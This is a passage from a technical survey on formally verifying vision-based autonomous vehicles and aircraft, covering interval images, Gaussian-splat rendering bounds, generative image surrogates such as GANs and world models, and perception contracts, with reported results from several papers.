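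Every position in an image-invariant region produces the same image, so the analyst only has to render one image and run the network on it once. The analyst does not need to bound the network's output, and the network's size hardly matters. The dynamics then move the whole set of positions forward. The new set usually overlaps several image-invariant regions, so the analyst splits it along their boundaries and repeats the process for each piece.

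The difficulty is the number of regions. If the camera always faces the same way, each pixel receives light from one fixed direction. The camera positions at which a given triangle edge appears exactly at that pixel lie in a plane, and crossing this plane can change the pixel's colour. Each combination of pixel and edge has its own plane, so ten edges and a 16 by 16 image give 2,560 planes, which can divide space into up to 2.8 billion regions. The real number is lower, because all the planes for one edge meet in a line and many planes miss the area where the drone flies. But in the worst case the number grows with the cube of the number of edges, and a detailed scene has thousands of edges.

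Most of these regions are also unnecessary. When a drone is in the middle of a wide road, a flipped pixel at the edge of the image rarely changes its command enough to matter, but the method still puts the positions on either side of the flip in separate regions.

### Interval images

To reduce this cost, *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D’Souza and colleagues) groups many images together. An interval image stores a lowest and highest value for each pixel, so one can cover a whole region of camera positions.

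For each triangle, the renderer calculates which pixels the triangle might cover and how far away it might be. It then merges the triangles pixel by pixel. A triangle that is certain to cover the pixel and be nearest hides the others. If the order is uncertain, the pixel's interval must include the colours of all the triangles that might be in front.

If the aircraft in the runway example may be anywhere within 5 m of the centreline, the near left corner can appear anywhere from column 306 to column 312. In a black-and-white drawing of the edges, each pixel in that stretch of the row gets the interval [0, 1]. The interval image therefore also contains pictures that no position of the aircraft produces, such as one in which the corner is missing and another in which it is seven pixels wide. The intervals lose the correlation between neighbouring pixels, and the same kind of loss makes boxes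 of states too large.

Bound propagation then gives limits on the network's output for the whole interval image. If the resulting set of states is safe, the analysis can move on. If it isn't, abstraction refinement splits the region of camera positions and renders a tighter interval image for each part. With enough splitting, most parts lie inside a single image-invariant region, where the lower and upper images coincide. This saves computation because the analysis only splits regions that it couldn't show to be safe as a whole.

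Computing even one interval image can take minutes. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports times for images of 49 by 49 pixels. In a scene with pine trees, the computation took 110 to 251 seconds for camera shifts of 0.01 or 0.02 units. In a second, more demanding scene, each run took 26 to 29 minutes. A closed-loop proof needs at least one interval image for each region at each time step. The method also covers only changes in the camera's position, so it cannot handle a drone that turns its camera.

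### Bounds on a scene learned from photographs

A triangle scene has to be built by hand or taken from a simulator, whereas a Gaussian splat scene is made from photographs of a real place. It consists of many soft blobs, called Gaussians or splats, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. An optimiser adjusts these properties until the rendered scene matches the photographs.

The renderer first moves each blob into the camera's coordinates and flattens it onto the image with the pinhole formula. Let mᵢ be the centre of the flattened blob i, Sᵢ its covariance matrix, which describes its width and tilt, and oᵢ its opacity. At a pixel in position q, the blob's effective opacity is

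aᵢ = oᵢ exp(−½ (q − mᵢ)ᵀ Sᵢ⁻¹ (q − mᵢ))

The blob is most opaque at its centre and fades outwards. The renderer then blends the colours cᵢ, with nearer blobs partly hiding the ones behind them:

pixel colour = sum over i of cᵢ aᵢ × (product of (1 − aⱼ) over all blobs j in front of i)

Li and colleagues calculate bounds on this colour for a range of camera positions and orientations. Most of the steps are continuous, and linear bound propagation handles them as it handles network layers. The inverse matrix Sᵢ⁻¹ and the depth order needed more work.

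The textbook way to invert a matrix divides by its determinant. If the determinant might be close to zero, the quotient might be enormous, and the bounds become useless. Li and colleagues instead invert one matrix S₀ from the middle of the range and express the other inverses as a series around it, which uses only addition and multiplication. Let r be the size of (S₀ − S)S₀⁻¹, a measure of how far S is from S₀. If r is less than 1, the error after the term of order k is at most

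‖S₀⁻¹‖ × rᵏ⁺¹ / (1 − r)

For r = 0.5 and the default order k = 8, the error is at most 0.4% of the size of S₀⁻¹. If r is 1 or more, the method splits the range of camera positions and repeats the calculation. In the paper's small numerical example, the bounds were 0.70 wide, compared with 1.22 for the textbook method, and random sampling found a spread of 0.66.

Sorting blobs by depth can make the bounds too loose when the order is uncertain. Suppose a red blob and a green blob both have an effective opacity of 0.8, and either might be in front. The front blob contributes 0.8 of its colour, and the one behind it contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the analysis sorts first, red could be in either place, so a bound that adds up the places counts it twice and gives 0.96 for red. Li and colleagues avoid sorting by comparing each blob with every other blob and multiplying its contribution by (1 −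 aⱼ) if blob j, with effective opacity aⱼ, is nearer. Red then appears only once in the sum, and its upper bound is the correct value of 0.8.

The method is sound, so no image from the chosen range of cameras falls outside the bounds. Li and colleagues measure tightness by the gap between the lower and upper colour of a pixel, averaged over the image. A gap of 1.73 means that the pixel could have any colour at all. A selection of their results, with camera shifts in the units of each scene, looks like this:

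| Scene | Splats | Camera moves by up to | Pixels | Time | Computed gap | Sampled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees | 113,368 | 10 along one axis, in 200 parts | 72 × 72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Toy bulldozer | 56,989 | 0.1 along each axis, in 20 parts | 80 × 80 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Airport | 878,217 | 0.5 along each axis | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Airport | 878,217 | a turn of 0.001 radians | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |
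| Tree stump | 751,333 | 0.002 along each axis | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Sampling misses some extreme images, so the true gap lies between the last two columns. For the airport, the computed gap is still 9 to 20 times the sampled one. The turn in the fourth row is less than a tenth of a degree. In 10 of the 13 tests, the bounds on at least one pixel covered essentially every colour.

Li and colleagues report that their splat method was 2 to 14 times faster than interval images on triangle scenes that they converted to splats, although it was only about 1.3 times faster for one view of the pine trees. The interval images were often tighter. For another view of the pine trees and a shift of 0.02, the average gap was 0.05 for interval images and 0.24 for splats. The splat method is fast enough to recover some of this tightness by splitting the range of cameras, and it can handle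 rotation.

Long, thin blobs also loosen the bounds, because their covariance matrices are nearly singular and a small change in the matrix can cause a large change in its inverse. For one such blob, an entry of the matrix that varied only between 0.316 and 0.320 led to an entry of the inverse that ranged from 38 to 52. Li and colleagues retrained the bulldozer scene with a penalty on thin blobs, and the bounds became much tighter. Because the penalty favors scene models that are easier to verify, it would be sensible to check that the retrained scene still matches the photographs.

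They leave closed-loop verification to future work, so it is still unknown whether a perception network can produce a useful state estimate from bounds this wide.

### Training the network on the geometry

NNLander-VeriF and interval images are used to verify networks that are already trained. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) uses the geometry to train the network as well as to verify it. The network estimates the camera's pose (its position and orientation) relative to a flat object of known shape, such as a road sign or runway markings.

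A geometric generative model calculates the black-and-white image of an object for any pose. It describes the object as a set of convex polygons and sets a pixel to 1 if it lies on the same side of every edge of a polygon. The model requires no training, because the camera's specifications and a drawing of the object determine all its parameters. It can generate as many labelled images as are needed to train a pose estimator.

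Santa Cruz and colleagues then test the trained estimator on a regular grid of poses with spacing η. Let ε be the largest error on the grid. Suppose that moving the camera by some distance changes the image by at most L₁ times that distance, and that changing the image by some amount changes the estimate by at most L₂ times that amount. Every pose is within η of a grid pose, so

error at any pose ≤ η (L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

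The full theorem adds to η an allowance δ for different poses that produce the same image. For a slow-vehicle sign, the grid had 1.58 million poses spaced 50 mm and 5° apart. With ε = 375.4 mm, L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 0.1651, the bound is 50 × 1.1651 + 375.4 ≈ 434 mm. The bound on rotation is 21.8°.

The weak point is L₁, which Santa Cruz and colleagues set to 1. In a black-and-white image, an arbitrarily small movement can flip a whole pixel when a corner of the sign crosses a pixel boundary, and no finite L₁ can account for that. They also set δ to 0 because no two grid poses gave the same image, although they note that movements smaller than a pixel leave the image unchanged. The reported accuracy tests on synthetic images used poses from the same grid, so they didn't check the positions in between, where L₁ and δ matter. The 434 mm figure is therefore closer to a careful estimate than to a proof.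 Bounding the image over each whole grid cell, as an interval image does, would fix this but take more computation.

The runway markings are a scale model 0.3 m long that the camera views from 1.2 to 4 m away. For them, the bound on the network's error is 2.03 m and 31.5°, which is too loose to be useful. A program that ignored the image and always reported the middle of the permitted region would be wrong by at most 1.64 m and 20°, if position error means straight-line distance. The network's median error is much smaller than its bound, at 0.13 m and 2.5°.

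Santa Cruz and colleagues compared their network with classical methods, which find the corners of the sign and solve for the pose. One of the best classical methods had a median position error of 3.7 mm, against 57.3 mm for the network. But it found a usable pose in only 84% of the images, and the method's rotation error reached 66° because the sign looks the same after a turn of 120°. The network produced a pose for every image, and its rotation error never exceeded 11.5°, partly because the permitted region excludes the orientations that could be confused.

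### Images the model cannot produce

A proof of this kind covers every image that the geometric model can produce, but a real camera also produces others. In NNLander-VeriF, the world contains only two white lines, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry say their method cannot include image noise. The later methods can include some of these effects.

Motion blur is perhaps the easiest effect to handle. While the shutter is open, each pixel averages the light it receives along the camera's path, and an average always lies between the lowest and highest values. An interval image that covers all the camera poses during the exposure therefore also contains the blurred image. The same is true of the bounds on a splat scene, but not of image-invariant regions, where the network receives only sharp images.

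A speck of dirt on the lens affects a limited number of pixels. The 2026 pose estimator allows for this with a budget of up to n wrong pixels, which adds L₂√n to the error bound wherever those pixels are. Santa Cruz and colleagues state that a large object in front of the sign, or a change in the lighting of the whole scene, would exceed the budget. Glare that washes out half the image would too.

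The splat method can include some changes in the scene itself. Li and colleagues varied the red component of two trees by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, moved the trees by up to a metre, and varied their opacity, and the bounds remained sound in each case. An analyst could use such ranges to cover faded paint or a parked vehicle whose exact position is uncertain. None of the methods in this section models glare, which a range of object colours doesn't capture because it arises inside the lens rather than on the surface of an object.

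Unknown objects are harder to deal with, and Santa Cruz and colleagues handle them by masking. They divide the permitted poses into cells and, for each cell, work out every pixel that the target could occupy. They then black out the rest of the image before passing it on. Objects elsewhere in the image no longer matter, and a few stray pixels inside the mask count against the budget. In a test with a real camera and the model runway, they used 27 cells and recorded 1,320 frames, of which they show 12 with the estimated pose and its error. The camera was an event camera, which records changes in brightness, and each black-and-white image combined ten frames of a tenth of a second each, long enough for a fast vehicle to move a long way.

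The same work directly compares a geometric model with a real camera. At 640 by 480 pixels, the corners of the slow-vehicle sign were up to about 3 pixels from their calculated positions. In the earlier runway example, 3 pixels at a distance of 1,000 m correspond to more than 5 m on the ground. A proof would have to include a margin of this size to apply to the real images.

An engineer can work out such a margin for a sign or a runway by measuring the object, but for ordinary traffic they would first have to model the shape of every vehicle that might appear ahead.

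## Learned image generators in place of the camera

A generative network can learn from example images what a runway or a stopped car looks like, so nobody has to model the shapes by hand. To use it as a perception surrogate, the analyst joins it to the perception network and the controller to get one larger network:

command = h(p(g(s, z)))

The generator is g, and p and h are the perception network and the controller, as before. The extra input z is a short list of numbers, called latents, that represents the environment. Changing z while keeping s fixed produces different images of the same situation.

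The combined network has only a few inputs, such as two state variables and two latents, although hundreds or thousands of pixel values pass between its layers. An analyst can therefore divide the state space into cells and bound the command for each cell, just as for a controller that reads the state directly. The set of images for each cell is precisely defined as all images g(s, z) with s in that cell and z in a given box. How closely those images resemble real ones depends on the generator's training. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) instead uses a geometric method that calculates bounds on each pixel from explicit movements of objects in the scene.

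### A generator for runway images

To build a surrogate for the taxiing aircraft, Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, at positions up to 11 m from the centreline and heading errors up to 30°. They reduced each image to the 8 by 16 pixels that TinyTaxiNet uses. All the images came from one 200-metre stretch of one runway, and they left other weather and times of day to future work. The surrogate's two latent variables mainly had to represent the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines, for example, whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

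The generator is a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), which means that it learns alongside an opponent. The opponent, called the discriminator D, receives an image and a state and estimates the probability that the image is real. Training adjusts the generator to lower the average of

log(1 − D(g(s, z), s))

This value falls as D assigns generated images a higher probability of being real. Training also adjusts D to tell generated images from real ones. This objective does not require the generator to reproduce every kind of real image, so a generator can also score well by repeatedly producing a few convincing pictures, a failure known as mode collapse.

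Most network verifiers could not process the resulting convolutional generator, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network with four layers of 256 ReLU units to replace it. They first trained it against the existing discriminator, but it collapsed and seemed to draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes. A proof based on that generator would have covered hardly any images with a dash in them. They then trained the small network mainly to copy the large generator's images pixel by pixel, which worked much better, and used this version for the verification.

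Katz and colleagues also had to choose a range for the latents, and this choice determined which images the proof would cover. In training, each latent varied between −1 and 1, but near the ends of this range the generator often produced images with visible flaws. They noticed this while studying their first verification results and used their judgement to cut the range to ±0.8, which removes about a third of the latent square. The cut barely affected how well the generator matched the training images.

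For each of the 16,384 cells, about 17 cm wide and half a degree tall, they calculated the smallest and largest steering angle over every state in the cell and every permitted latent. From these they found all the cells that the aircraft might enter next. Let F(c) be 1 if the aircraft might leave the runway from cell c and 0 if it cannot. Every cell outside the runway has F = 1, and for the others

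F(c) = the largest F(c′) among all cells c′ that can follow c

Repeating this calculation until nothing changes gives the full map of safe cells. From any position on the runway, the aircraft provably stays within the 10 m limits if its heading error is reasonably small. The inconclusive cells on the runway are near its edges, where the aircraft is pointing outwards. Katz and colleagues think the aircraft probably doesn't have time to turn back from there.

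They also followed the reachable set forward from all of the benchmark's starting states. After 16 seconds it had shrunk to a small region around the centreline and stopped changing, so the aircraft stays in that region from then on.

Cai and colleagues repeated this analysis on the same grid with tighter methods. Katz and colleagues' method gave a final region of 661 cells. A one-step method that kept the correlation between state and command reduced it to 383, and a two-step method that also unrolled two steps of the loop reduced it to 240. All three methods proved the aircraft safe, but with cells twice as wide and twice as tall, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. The two-step method took 3,955 hours of computing, compared with 51 hours for the one-step method.

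### Measuring what the generator can reproduce

All these results hold for generated images, so Katz and colleagues proposed a measure of how much of the real variety the generator covers. For each training image oᵢ with state sᵢ, they find the closest image that the generator can produce for that state:

distance of oᵢ = smallest value of ‖g(sᵢ, z) − oᵢ‖ over all permitted z

The recall at a threshold r is the fraction of training images whose distance to the closest image the generator can produce is at most r. A network verifier finds this minimum distance to within a tolerance, whereas an ordinary search might miss a closer image.

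A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel has changed from white to black, or that all 128 pixels are wrong by about 9% of the brightness range. For the generator Katz and colleagues used, even the worst-matched training image differed from its match only by a slight change in the angle of the runway's edge line. For the collapsed generator, the worst match was missing large parts of a centreline dash. The recall measure therefore detected the problem they had already seen by eye and gave them a number for comparing generators.

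A high recall doesn't mean the proof covers the real images. With two latents, the generated images for one state form a two-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, and a real image will almost never lie exactly on it. To cover real images within a distance r of the surface, the analyst would have to add every disturbance of size up to r to every generated image and repeat the proof. Katz and colleagues mention combining latents with noise as future work. The added noise would loosen the bounds on the steering angle, and it is unclear how many cells could still be proven safe.

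The measure also uses the training images, so it can't show how well the generator would reproduce another stretch of runway or the same stretch at dusk.

### The braking car and its undecided cells

A runway in 128 grey pixels is a very simple scene. For the braking car, Cai and colleagues trained a GAN that produces 32 by 32 pixel greyscale images from the distance to the obstacle and four latent variables. They divided the distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s, and ran 5,000 simulations from each cell. A cell counted as falsified if any of its simulations ended in a collision. They then tried to prove the remaining cells safe.

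With three steps unrolled, the analysis verified 2,669 cells, falsified 3,463 and left 3,868 unresolved. The falsified cells are weak evidence against the perception network, because even full braking cannot prevent a collision from about 32% of the grid. Perception or the controller could be at fault only in the remaining falsified cells, which make up less than 3% of the grid, and some of these straddle the boundary of the region where a collision is unavoidable.

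Most of the unresolved cells result from imprecision in the analysis. A car about 60 m from the obstacle and moving at no more than 0.3 m/s will stop within three steps, after moving a few centimetres. But in a one-step analysis, a car at the edge of its cell nearest the obstacle crosses into the next cell, and is then treated as if it could be anywhere in that cell, still moving at up to 0.3 m/s. After about 100 repetitions, the positions considered possible include the obstacle. For this reason, the one-step method verified no cells. Unrolling two steps raised the number to 384, and three steps to 2,669.

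Cai and colleagues confirmed this explanation by slowing the controller down. At 10 updates per second instead of 20, the car drove slightly worse and simulations falsified 1.7% more cells. Yet the share of unresolved cells dropped from 38.7% to 7.4%, because the analysis rounded the car's position to whole cells fewer times. At 5 updates per second, it dropped to 3.5%. A designer who judged the controllers by the number of verified cells would pick the slowest one, although it has the most collisions.

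Cai and colleagues describe each of the generator's four latents as a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, but for the verification they restricted all four to between −0.01 and 0.01. The chance that four such random numbers all fall in this range is about four in a billion, so the proof probably covers little more than one picture for each distance. Cai and colleagues say that wider ranges would need further improvements in scalability.

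### Generators without latents

One way to avoid the difficulty that latents add is to remove them. In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replaced the camera with a world model, a network that learns to predict how an environment looks or behaves. Theirs is deterministic because it has no latents. It takes only state variables and always produces the same image for the same state. The images are greyscale and measure 96 by 96 pixels.

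They trained the generator directly on pairs of states and images, without a discriminator, to minimise

pixel error + λ × (command on generated image − command on real image)²

The pixel error gives extra weight to dark pixels because the important objects in these scenes are darker than the background. The second term penalises images that look right but make the controller issue a different command.

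Geng and colleagues tested a deterministic generator on a cart that balances a pole, an underpowered car that has to climb a hill, a pendulum and a braking car, each for 20 steps. They compared it with a GAN with two latents, using the same verifier for both. For each set of starting states, the verifier calculated a lower and an upper bound on the safety margin, the amount by which the system meets its requirement. The gap between these bounds was 1.9 to 69 times narrower with the deterministic generator, and the mean squared error of its images was 3.2 to 16.6 times lower.

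Some of this advantage comes from the choice of problem. Geng and colleagues assume that the camera produces exactly one image for each state, in which case latents only add images that never occur. On a real road, where the light changes, a deterministic generator trained on both bright and dark images of the same scene would probably output an image of intermediate brightness, which the camera might never produce. Geng and colleagues expect difficulties with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

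In their experiments, removing the latents tightened the bounds, while adding the command term made the simulated vehicle follow the real one more closely. For the hill-climbing car, the command term reduced the average deviation between the two trajectories from 3.05% of the state range to 0.07%. For the braking car, the deviation fell only from 5.28% to 4.45%, compared with 5.26% for the GAN.

The drawback of the command term is that it fits the generator to the controller being checked. When Geng and colleagues raised λ to 100, the image error grew to between 2.8 and 10.8 times its value without the term, but the trajectories still matched, because the generator had learned to produce whatever pixels that controller responds to. They used a λ of 0.1 to avoid this. Even so, an engineer who changes the controller should check the generator again, and probably retrain it.

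Geng and colleagues also measured where the looseness in their bounds came from. On average, the image generator and controller together caused 67% to 78% of it, and the vehicle's dynamics caused the rest. The generator and controller's share was 36% to 62% for the smallest sets of starting states and 83% to 96% for the largest. Splitting the starting states helps, but it must be done along the variables that change the images most. On a four-variable version of the braking problem, the best splitting rule still left 56% of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds.

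### Latents with a physical meaning

In their work on stochastic world models, Akinwande and colleagues keep the latents but tie each one to a physical quantity. For the braking car with colour images, the only latent is the altitude of the sun, from 0° at the horizon to 90° overhead. An engineer can understand and question a proof for "any sun altitude from 0° to 90°", but not one for "four random numbers between −0.01 and 0.01".

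The generator first turns the state into a coarse grid of 4 by 4 positions with 32 numbers at each. Three further stages double the resolution to 8, 16 and then 32 positions per side. At the end of these stages there are eight channels, each a pattern of 32 by 32 values that depends only on the state. The latent then rescales and shifts each channel as a whole:

new channel = (1 + γ(z)) × old channel + β(z)

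Here γ and β are weighted sums of the latents plus a constant, with separate values for each channel. One more layer combines the eight channels into a colour image, and the latents rescale and shift its red, green and blue channels in the same way. The state therefore determines where things are in the image, and the sun mostly changes their brightness and colour. Because of this division, the generator can imitate a shadow growing longer as the sun sinks only by strengthening some of its eight patterns and weakening others.

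Akinwande and colleagues chose every operation with the verifier in mind. The product of γ(z) and a channel value h needs special treatment, because both factors vary. Suppose that γ lies between a and b, and h between c and d. Then γ − a and h − c are never negative, so neither is their product:

(γ − a)(h − c) ≥ 0, and therefore γh ≥ a·h + c·γ − a·c

The right-hand side is linear in γ and h, so linear bound propagation can use it. Three similar inequalities complete the enclosure.

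To train the model, they recorded 13,056 frames from 240 drives in the simulator CARLA, each with a fixed sun altitude. The training compares generated frames with recorded ones and doesn't involve the controller's response. It takes about 30 seconds on an H100. They then tested the model on drives that it had not seen in training:

| Benchmark | Generator | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
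|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Large GAN | 2.76 million | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Small GAN copied from it | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
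| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The pixel error is a root mean square on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images.

The world models do better in every row, but the comparison for the braking car favours them. They learned from drives recorded in the same way as the test drives, while the training images for the two braking GANs are unpublished and may have been recorded under other conditions. The colour world model also received the correct sun altitude for each test frame, whereas the GANs' latents stayed at the middle of their range. For taxiing, the comparison favours the small GAN, which had indirectly learned from the test images. The best colour model still has a pixel error of 0.118, or about 30 levels out of 255.

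### Resolving the braking benchmark

Akinwande and colleagues combined simulation, splitting, unrolling and backward analysis in one procedure. They first applied it to the greyscale GAN that Cai and colleagues had released, then to the colour world model:

| Generator and method | GPU-hours | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, three steps unrolled | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
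| Greyscale GAN, combined procedure | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model, combined procedure | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The combined procedure decided every cell of the greyscale benchmark. Of the 3,868 cells that had been unresolved, all but one were safe. Backward analysis verified 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells, while unrolling verified only three, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why. The times in the first two rows are only roughly comparable, because Cai and colleagues used a mixture of machines and report the 374 hours for the slower controller with 10 updates per second. About 1,030 of the 1,043 hours were spent on the cells that the earlier method had left unresolved.

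This is a large improvement in verification, but the claim is no broader, because the generator is the same and its latents still range only from −0.01 to 0.01. Akinwande and colleagues also don't claim that the bounds remain sound despite rounding errors in the software that calculates them.

The colour result covers more varied images but is still small in scale, with frames of 32 by 32 pixels and a perception network of 98,000 parameters. The procedure has yet to analyse 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing them would bring the total computation to about 3,600 GPU-hours, or five months on a single GPU.

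Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the perception network. The one released with the colour benchmark uses attention, a type of layer that lets every part of the image influence how the network weighs every other part. Attention is common in modern vision networks, but verifiers have no efficient way to bound it. To measure how much it slows verification, the researchers ran the verifier on the same block of cells for about 10 GPU-hours with each of three perception networks. It processed 120 cells with the convolutional network, 55 with an attention network of similar size and accuracy, and 10 with the released network, which has 1.73 million parameters. The released network was also the most accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 m against 0.38 m for the other two, so choosing the network that is easiest to verify would more than double the error.

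Cai and colleagues verified a colour system with attention, but only with the slower controller. After 3,609 GPU-hours, they had proved 5,707 cells safe and left 7.8% undecided. Akinwande and colleagues found that the verification problem for the same colour GAN at 20 updates per second did not fit in an H100 GPU's memory.

### Learning only the noise

A generator that has to learn the whole scene spends much of its capacity on things that an engineer may already know, such as the shape of the road. Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, learn only the difference between a nominal model and the real sensor. The nominal model, which they call canonical, describes what the sensor would record under ideal conditions and comes from geometry or a simulator. A second, learned model then adds the noise:

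measurement = noise model(canonical measurement, δ)

where δ sets the intensity, such as the amount of blur. The noise model can be small, and an engineer can combine one canonical model with several noise models to cover different conditions.

Waite and colleagues treat gradual and abrupt noise differently. Blur or a change in contrast may alter every pixel, but it does so in much the same way from one state to the next, so a small generative network can learn it. When a laser beam bounces off a metal surface, however, its reading jumps from the true distance to the maximum range. A neural network's output varies continuously, so a generator that reproduces both values must also produce the values in between. The verifier would then have to consider many readings that never occur.

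For abrupt noise, Waite and colleagues train a classifier to predict which readings the noise will affect. The model replaces only those readings with a fixed value. For a reflected laser beam, that value is the sensor's maximum range. For glare, which the geometric camera models leave out, they suggest setting the affected pixels to white.

They verified that the hill-climbing car reaches its goal under a range of blur and contrast levels. They also verified a small racing car that steers by LiDAR, with a noise model trained on real scans and an extra network that removes noise. In earlier work, the same kind of noise was associated with crashes of the real car. To keep the verification manageable, they used 21 laser beams instead of the usual 1,081. The glare model has been proposed but not tested, since the only experiment with abrupt noise used LiDAR rather than a camera.

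### What a proof about generated images leaves open

Proving a system safe with an image generator does not guarantee that it is safe in the real world, where its images come from a camera. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that their method, unlike simulation and testing, can analyse whole sets of states and latents. Simulation, however, can run the full perception network on detailed images, and none of the surrogates described here comes close to that.

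It helps to state what would have to be true for the proof to carry over. The strictest condition is that the generator can produce every image that the camera might capture, which is hopeless for the reasons given above. But if the controller receives only the state estimate, a weaker condition is enough:

for every state s and permitted environment e, some z in the box gives p(g(s, z)) = p(c(s, e))

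For every real image, some generated image for the same state must lead to the same estimate, though the two images may look quite different. The analysis allows any z at every step, so if this condition holds, every real trajectory is also a trajectory of the surrogate system, and the proof covers it.

Pixel error and structural similarity don't test this condition. Waite and colleagues point out that a model may score badly for placing noise one pixel away from the right position, even though the vehicle would behave the same. Conversely, turning a runway's edge line by a degree changes few pixels but may change the estimated heading. Waite and colleagues therefore compare the estimates, the commands or the number of unsafe events that result from real and modelled measurements. Katz and colleagues plot the network's estimates for real and generated images and find similar errors. Geng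 and colleagues measure the difference in commands.

Comparisons of this kind are more relevant, but they describe typical behaviour on a sample of images. A perception network tends to fail on unusual images, such as one with an odd shadow or a fresh tyre mark, and a generator trained to reproduce typical images is likely to omit these. The average error could therefore be small even if the generator never produces the images that cause accidents. In most of these comparisons, the "real" images also come from a simulator, X-Plane or CARLA, so even a perfect generator would reproduce the simulator's images rather than those of a physical camera.

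Extra images from the generator that the camera would never produce don't invalidate a proof, but they can cause the verifier to report a collision that could not happen. An engineer can check a reported collision by running the simulator from the same starting state, using the simulator's own images.

The weaker condition can also be tested more directly. For each labelled image, an analyst can calculate the range of estimates that the generator allows at the labelled state and check whether the network's estimate for the real image falls within it. This requires one numerical comparison per image, and the generated images no longer need to resemble real ones.

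## Perception contracts: bounding the estimation error

Because the controller receives only the state estimate, an analyst can leave out the images and work with a perception contract. For every true state s, the contract gives a set M(s) of estimates that perception may produce, such as all positions within 0.5 m of the true one.

The analyst then has to establish two things:

- **Conformance:** the real perception keeps to the contract. For every state s in the region under study and every permitted environment e, the estimate p(c(s, e)) lies in M(s).
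- **Correctness:** the contract is strong enough. If perception reports any estimate in M(s) at each step, even the least favourable one, the vehicle never enters the unsafe set.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) shows by induction that a system with both properties is safe. The real estimate at the start lies in M(s), so the real next state is one the correctness proof covers. The same holds at every later step.

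Perception has to conform to the contract wherever the vehicle goes, but the analyst doesn't yet know where that is. In practice, the analyst chooses a generous region and checks conformance there. This is enough if the correctness proof shows that a vehicle obeying the contract never leaves the region.

Loosening a contract makes it easier for a network to conform but harder to prove the system correct. If M(s) contains every possible estimate, any network conforms, but the contract doesn't help prove correctness. If M(s) contains only the true value, correctness is as easy as possible to prove, but a real network will violate the contract almost immediately.

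Proving correctness involves no images or large network, so engineers can use established methods for control systems. Mitra and colleagues consider this the main benefit of the approach. They also point out that network verifiers cannot prove conformance, because the contract relates the estimate to the true position rather than to the pixels.

### Why the bound should depend on the state

The simplest contract allows the same error everywhere. This is often wasteful, as an invented variant of the earlier centreline example shows. The controller now corrects a fraction k of the estimated distance, where k is between 0 and 1:

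next x = x − k x̂

The estimate is wrong by at most 0.5 m plus 0.4 times the true distance:

|x̂ − x| ≤ 0.5 + 0.4 |x|

Writing the estimate as the true distance plus an error gives

|next x| ≤ (1 − k)|x| + k(0.5 + 0.4|x|) = |x| − k(0.6|x| − 0.5)

The last bracket is positive whenever |x| is above 0.83 m, so the vehicle moves closer to the centreline until it is within about 0.83 m, and then stays within that distance.

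Now suppose that the analyst uses a single number instead. Over a range of 8 m on either side, the worst error is 0.5 + 0.4 × 8 = 3.7 m. If the error could be 3.7 m everywhere, the same calculation gives

|next x| ≤ |x| − k(|x| − 3.7)

and shows only that the vehicle settles within 3.7 m. For k = 0.5 and a start 8 m from the centreline, the two bounds on the distance develop as follows:

| Step | Error bound depends on x | Error bound is 3.7 m everywhere |
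|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 m | 8.00 m |
| 1 | 5.85 m | 5.85 m |
| 2 | 4.35 m | 4.78 m |
| 5 | 2.04 m | 3.83 m |
| 10 | 1.04 m | 3.70 m |
| 20 | 0.84 m | 3.70 m |

Better mathematics would not improve the figures in the right-hand column, because the uniform contract allows a network to output "on the centreline" when the vehicle is 3.7 m away. The controller then makes no correction, and the vehicle stays 3.7 m off. The state-dependent contract rules this out because it allows an error of at most 1.98 m at that distance.

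The same network satisfies both contracts, but only the state-dependent one can be used to prove that the vehicle stays within 1.5 m of the centreline if it starts within that distance, as in Boeing's main requirement for the taxiing aircraft.

The rate at which the error grows with distance from the centreline matters more than its size at the centreline. If the error is at most a + b|x|, where x is the vehicle's offset, the vehicle settles within a/(1 − b) of the centreline. With a = 0.5 m, raising b from 0.4 to 0.9 increases this limit from 0.83 m to 5 m. If b is 1 or more, the network could output "on the centreline" from any position, so it is impossible to prove that the vehicle settles.

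### Contracts that are correct by construction

For a real network, someone has to find M. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) start from the safety requirement and make the contract as loose as the requirement allows. They apply this method to lane keeping in a simulated electric car. The LaneNet network finds the lane markings in 512 × 256-pixel images, and other software then calculates the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading error.

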